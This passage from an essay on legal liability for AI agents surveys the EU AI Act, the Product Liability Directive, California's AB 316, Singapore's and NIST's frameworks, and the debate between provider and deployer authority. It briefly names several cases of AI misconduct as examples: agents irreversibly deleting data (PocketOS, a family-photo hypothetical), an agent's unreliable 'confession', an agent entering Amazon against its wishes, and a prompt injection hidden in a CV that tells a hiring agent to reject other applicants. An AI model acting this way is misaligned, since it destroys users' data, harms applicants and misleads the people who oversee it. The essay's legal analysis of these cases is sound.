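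The Omnibus requires the original provider to help such a hotel by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Providers therefore have a strong reason to include that statement, and customers who ignore it get no help, even though they probably understand the risks least.

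Dividing the roles also divides supervision. If Google had built the hiring agent itself, the EU's AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. Because a separate company built it, the AI Office supervises Gemini, while national authorities supervise the software company and the hotel chain. After a serious accident, three authorities in different countries might each examine part of the same supply chain.

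### Where tool suppliers and executing services appear

Article 25(4) is the Act's main provision on suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that this extends the Act's duties of cooperation beyond the operators of high-risk systems to their suppliers.

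The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the article's list, so Google clearly needs an agreement with the software company. It also made breaches of the article punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported both changes while officials were still negotiating them.

A company that sells an MCP server for searching CVs would also need an agreement, because it supplies a tool, but a volunteer who publishes a similar server under an open-source licence would not. This exemption spares volunteers the problem that a liability shift would create for them, but the software company has to find out for itself how the volunteer's server behaves.

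The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a developer like Moonshot apparently needs a written agreement with anyone who builds a high-risk system on its downloaded weights. This seems hard to arrange when the developer doesn't know who has downloaded them, though standard terms attached to the licence might be enough. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract templates, but the article mentions them only for tools, services, components and processes.

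The wording is less clear for executing services. The hiring agent books interviews through a calendar host and sends rejections through an email host, and each host might be supplying a "service" that the agent uses. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the article, gives examples such as training, testing and integrating a model into software. Those are all part of building the system, which suggests that legislators meant the software company's own suppliers rather than every service on which the finished agent acts.

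The article fits even less well when an agent uses a service as an ordinary customer would. When Perplexity's Comet shopped on Amazon's site, Amazon supplied nothing to Perplexity and was trying to keep the agent out, so it would not be sensible to require the two companies to sign a cooperation agreement.

Even where Article 25(4) applies to an executing service, it only requires the service to assist the system provider. The service doesn't have to offer narrower access tokens, delay a deletion or ask its account holder to confirm an unusual request. The AI Act therefore leaves out several of the most useful controls in the earlier cases. This is partly deliberate, since the Act regulates AI, and a cloud host that receives a delete command may have no AI in it.

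### When an agent deletes somebody's data

Fines for breaching the AI Act don't compensate victims. Victims can seek compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a new version applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 version still governs older products.

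The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), this includes online services and AI systems but not free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) adds that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

Claimants in different countries may get these rights at different times, because a directive takes effect through national laws. Baird (2026) reported in September that three of the 27 member states had finished writing their laws and twelve had drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, people generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

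The directive also restricts who can claim and for what. According to a European Parliament summary, any natural person (a human being, not a company) can seek compensation for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data "not used for professional purposes".

Suppose an agent deletes the hotel chain's booking database. The chain can't claim under the directive, both because it is a company and because the data was professional. A European equivalent of PocketOS couldn't claim either, for the same reasons. Both businesses would have to rely on their contracts or on general negligence law, and software contracts commonly cap the damages a customer can recover. A self-employed photographer is a natural person but still couldn't claim for lost client files, because the directive's recitals exclude data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately.

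Suppose a woman asks an agent to free up space in her online storage, and it deletes twelve years of family photographs. She can claim because she is a natural person and the photographs were private. She has to show that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and an agent that permanently deletes family photographs without asking seems likely to count as defective. The manufacturer might answer that she had told it to delete files and had approved the list.

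Even if she wins, she may not receive much. Family photographs have no market price, and the directive leaves compensation for distress to national law. If the storage company can restore the photographs at no cost, she may have no loss to claim for.

She might also have a case against the storage company, since its online software can be a product too. According to the European Parliament's summary, a court should consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. Many people now connect agents to their files, so she could argue that a storage service is defective if it lets one request from an agent erase everything immediately and permanently. No court has considered this argument, but it is probably the closest EU law comes to rewarding a delay like Railway's. However, it would affect only services that hold consumers' data,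 and Railway's customers are mostly developers and businesses.

The directive wouldn't help someone whose agent bought the wrong flight, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. That customer would have to rely on payment law.

### California, Singapore and NIST

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. Anyone sued for harm allegedly caused by an AI they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the blame.

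AB 316 therefore doesn't decide who pays. In a dispute over the hiring agent, neither the software company nor the hotel chain could avoid liability by blaming the agent, but each could still blame the other. The law also doesn't seem to cover an executing service that had no part in making or using the agent, so a host in Railway's position could probably still blame its customer's AI in a California court.

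Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in 2026. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes it as a practical guide for companies that deploy agents. Under the framework, these companies should keep people accountable, maintain meaningful human control, and allocate responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside parties. Unlike the AI Act, it covers agents directly, but it is only guidance.

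The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also works through voluntary standards. In early 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre consulted on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. This work addresses the practical problem more directly than most legislation does, because an email host can't apply a rule to agents until it can recognise them, and a deployer can't limit an agent's authority if the agent uses an employee's login.

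| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines | Model providers, system providers and deployers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national laws | Mainly manufacturers, including software developers |
| California's AB 316 | Yes, in lawsuits under Californian law | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents |
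| NIST's work on agents | No | Any organisation that chooses to follow it |

Voluntary standards can gain some legal force over time. A customer can write one into a contract, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may ask why it ignored a well-known standard. Optional web security measures also became harder to ignore over time, though mostly because of pressure from browser makers.

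### Who should have the final word

These instruments assign duties, but they don't settle whose decision prevails when a provider and a deployer disagree about a particular action. Wang argues that the deployer's should, because the organisation that authorises an action knows its own rules, contracts and approval procedures, and bears the consequences. A model provider that could overrule the deployer would have "authority without consequence", in Wang's words.

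Wang deliberately uses ordinary examples, in which an agent is about to send documents to an outside law firm, change a setting on a live system, or give a contractor temporary access. The provider receives the command but doesn't know whether the law firm is an approved recipient, how much of the business depends on the system, or who is allowed to grant the contractor an exception. This argument is persuasive, and the calendar assistant's salary email supports it.

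As an exception, Wang accepts that providers should control the release of models and access to dangerous capabilities, because they may see signs of dangerous biological or hacking abilities before any customer could. They could even have an emergency veto. Wang objects only to extending that authority to everyday business decisions.

Wang also promotes a scheme for putting deployers in charge, called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, and this influences the comparison. Wang scores the two approaches on six criteria, and the deployer's approach scores higher on five. Two of those five, working across different companies' software and leaving a complete record, closely match what the scheme offers.

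The survey of public policy is also weaker than it looks. Wang finds that frameworks in Singapore, Japan and the United States favour placing responsibility on deployers, but the documents cited are largely guides for organisations that use AI, so they naturally focus on what those organisations should do. By Wang's own assessment, the EU leans towards providers, and its rules are the ones in the comparison that carry large fines.

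A more basic difficulty is that the deployer often doesn't bear the consequences of its agent's mistakes. If the hiring agent wrongly rejects a qualified cook, the cook loses a job and the hotel may never notice. PocketOS suffered badly from its agent's mistake, but so did the car rental firms, which had no say in how it used the agent. Wang's argument works best when an agent's mistakes mainly harm its deployer. Otherwise, the law first has to make the deployer compensate the victims, and existing laws only partly do this.

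The case for provider duties starts with the fact that a provider can test a model far more thoroughly than a hotel can, and one improvement reaches every customer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which is more reliable at the model than in each product built on it. They also warn that software companies in the United States have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who had little practical control. A small business given "final authority" over its agent may in practice be blamed for failures it had little power to prevent.

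Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) complicate both sides of the dispute by arguing in *Position* that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what other people add to it after training. A developer can connect a model to better tools, make several copies work together, or let it reason for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to work through the problems. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.

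If this is right, a provider can't discover everything its model might do by testing it before release. That weakens the part of the case for providers that Wang accepts, because a dangerous ability may first appear in a system that someone else built. But this doesn't make the hotel chain any better at detecting the danger. Goemans and colleagues would keep the controls on models and add others for the systems built on them, the organisations that supply them, interactions between agents, and the cloud companies that run them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from sharing responsibility more widely, though such rules would also cover Google's own agents and large cloud business.

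*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise, written from the perspective of regulated businesses such as banks. No company in the supply chain has complete information, and some risks arise only when parts of the chain interact. The business that uses the AI would therefore remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would answer for the risks they help create, according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) similarly starts from control, foreseeability and benefit in assigning responsibility.

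This is close to Calabresi's approach, and it seems better than letting one party decide everything. A provider should be able to refuse help with a bioweapon whatever the deployer wants, and a hotel should decide whom it interviews. An executing service must also be free to refuse an action that would harm its other customers. But under such a flexible rule, somebody has to work out afterwards who knew what and who could have acted. The chip rule for card payments avoids this problem.

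### Why missing logs can defeat any of these rules

Suppose the hotel chain discovers that its agent has rejected 300 applicants who met every requirement. The manager may have worded the instructions badly, the software company may have released a faulty update, Google may have changed the model, or an applicant may have hidden a sentence in a CV telling the agent to reject everyone else. A different party would be at fault in each case, but the rejection emails would look the same.

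To tell them apart, an investigator needs the instructions, the software and model versions, the text the agent had read, and the sequence of tool calls. These records may be split among three companies. The email host can show only that it received 300 requests with a valid token.

Article 26 requires the hotel to keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the hotel may control none of them. The Act gives the software company a similar duty with the same limit. Neither duty covers records that an executing service holds, and MCP doesn't require an outside server to pass on the identifier that would link its records to the agent's. An applicant who first suspects a problem after eight months may find that all the relevant records have been lawfully deleted.

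A policy on logs isn't enough either. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping rules but often can't prove that the rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

The agent's own account is no substitute for logs, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's "confession" was weak evidence.

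Without records, whoever suffered the loss usually bears it. AB 316 prevents the software company from blaming the AI, but the applicants still have to prove that the company's product caused the harm. The written agreement between Google and the software company is of little use if neither can show which of them introduced the fault. Wang's deployer may have final authority but be unable to prove that it ever exercised it.

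The Product Liability Directive goes furthest towards solving this. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes rules on access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Good logs therefore help an honest manufacturer defend itself. But the applicants can't use these rules, because the directive doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity.

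Wang's scheme is most convincing on this point, regardless of who makes the final decision. It would attach the approval, the action and its outcome to a single record that survives a change of model or software. A deployer can get much of the benefit without that scheme by requiring in its contracts that each supplier keep specified logs for a fixed period and hand them over after an accident. For high-risk systems, such a clause would fit naturally in the agreements that Article 25(4) already requires. A hotel chain may have enough buying power to get this clause from a small software company, but a company the size of PocketOS would have to accept whatever records Anthropic, Cursor and Railway chose to keep.
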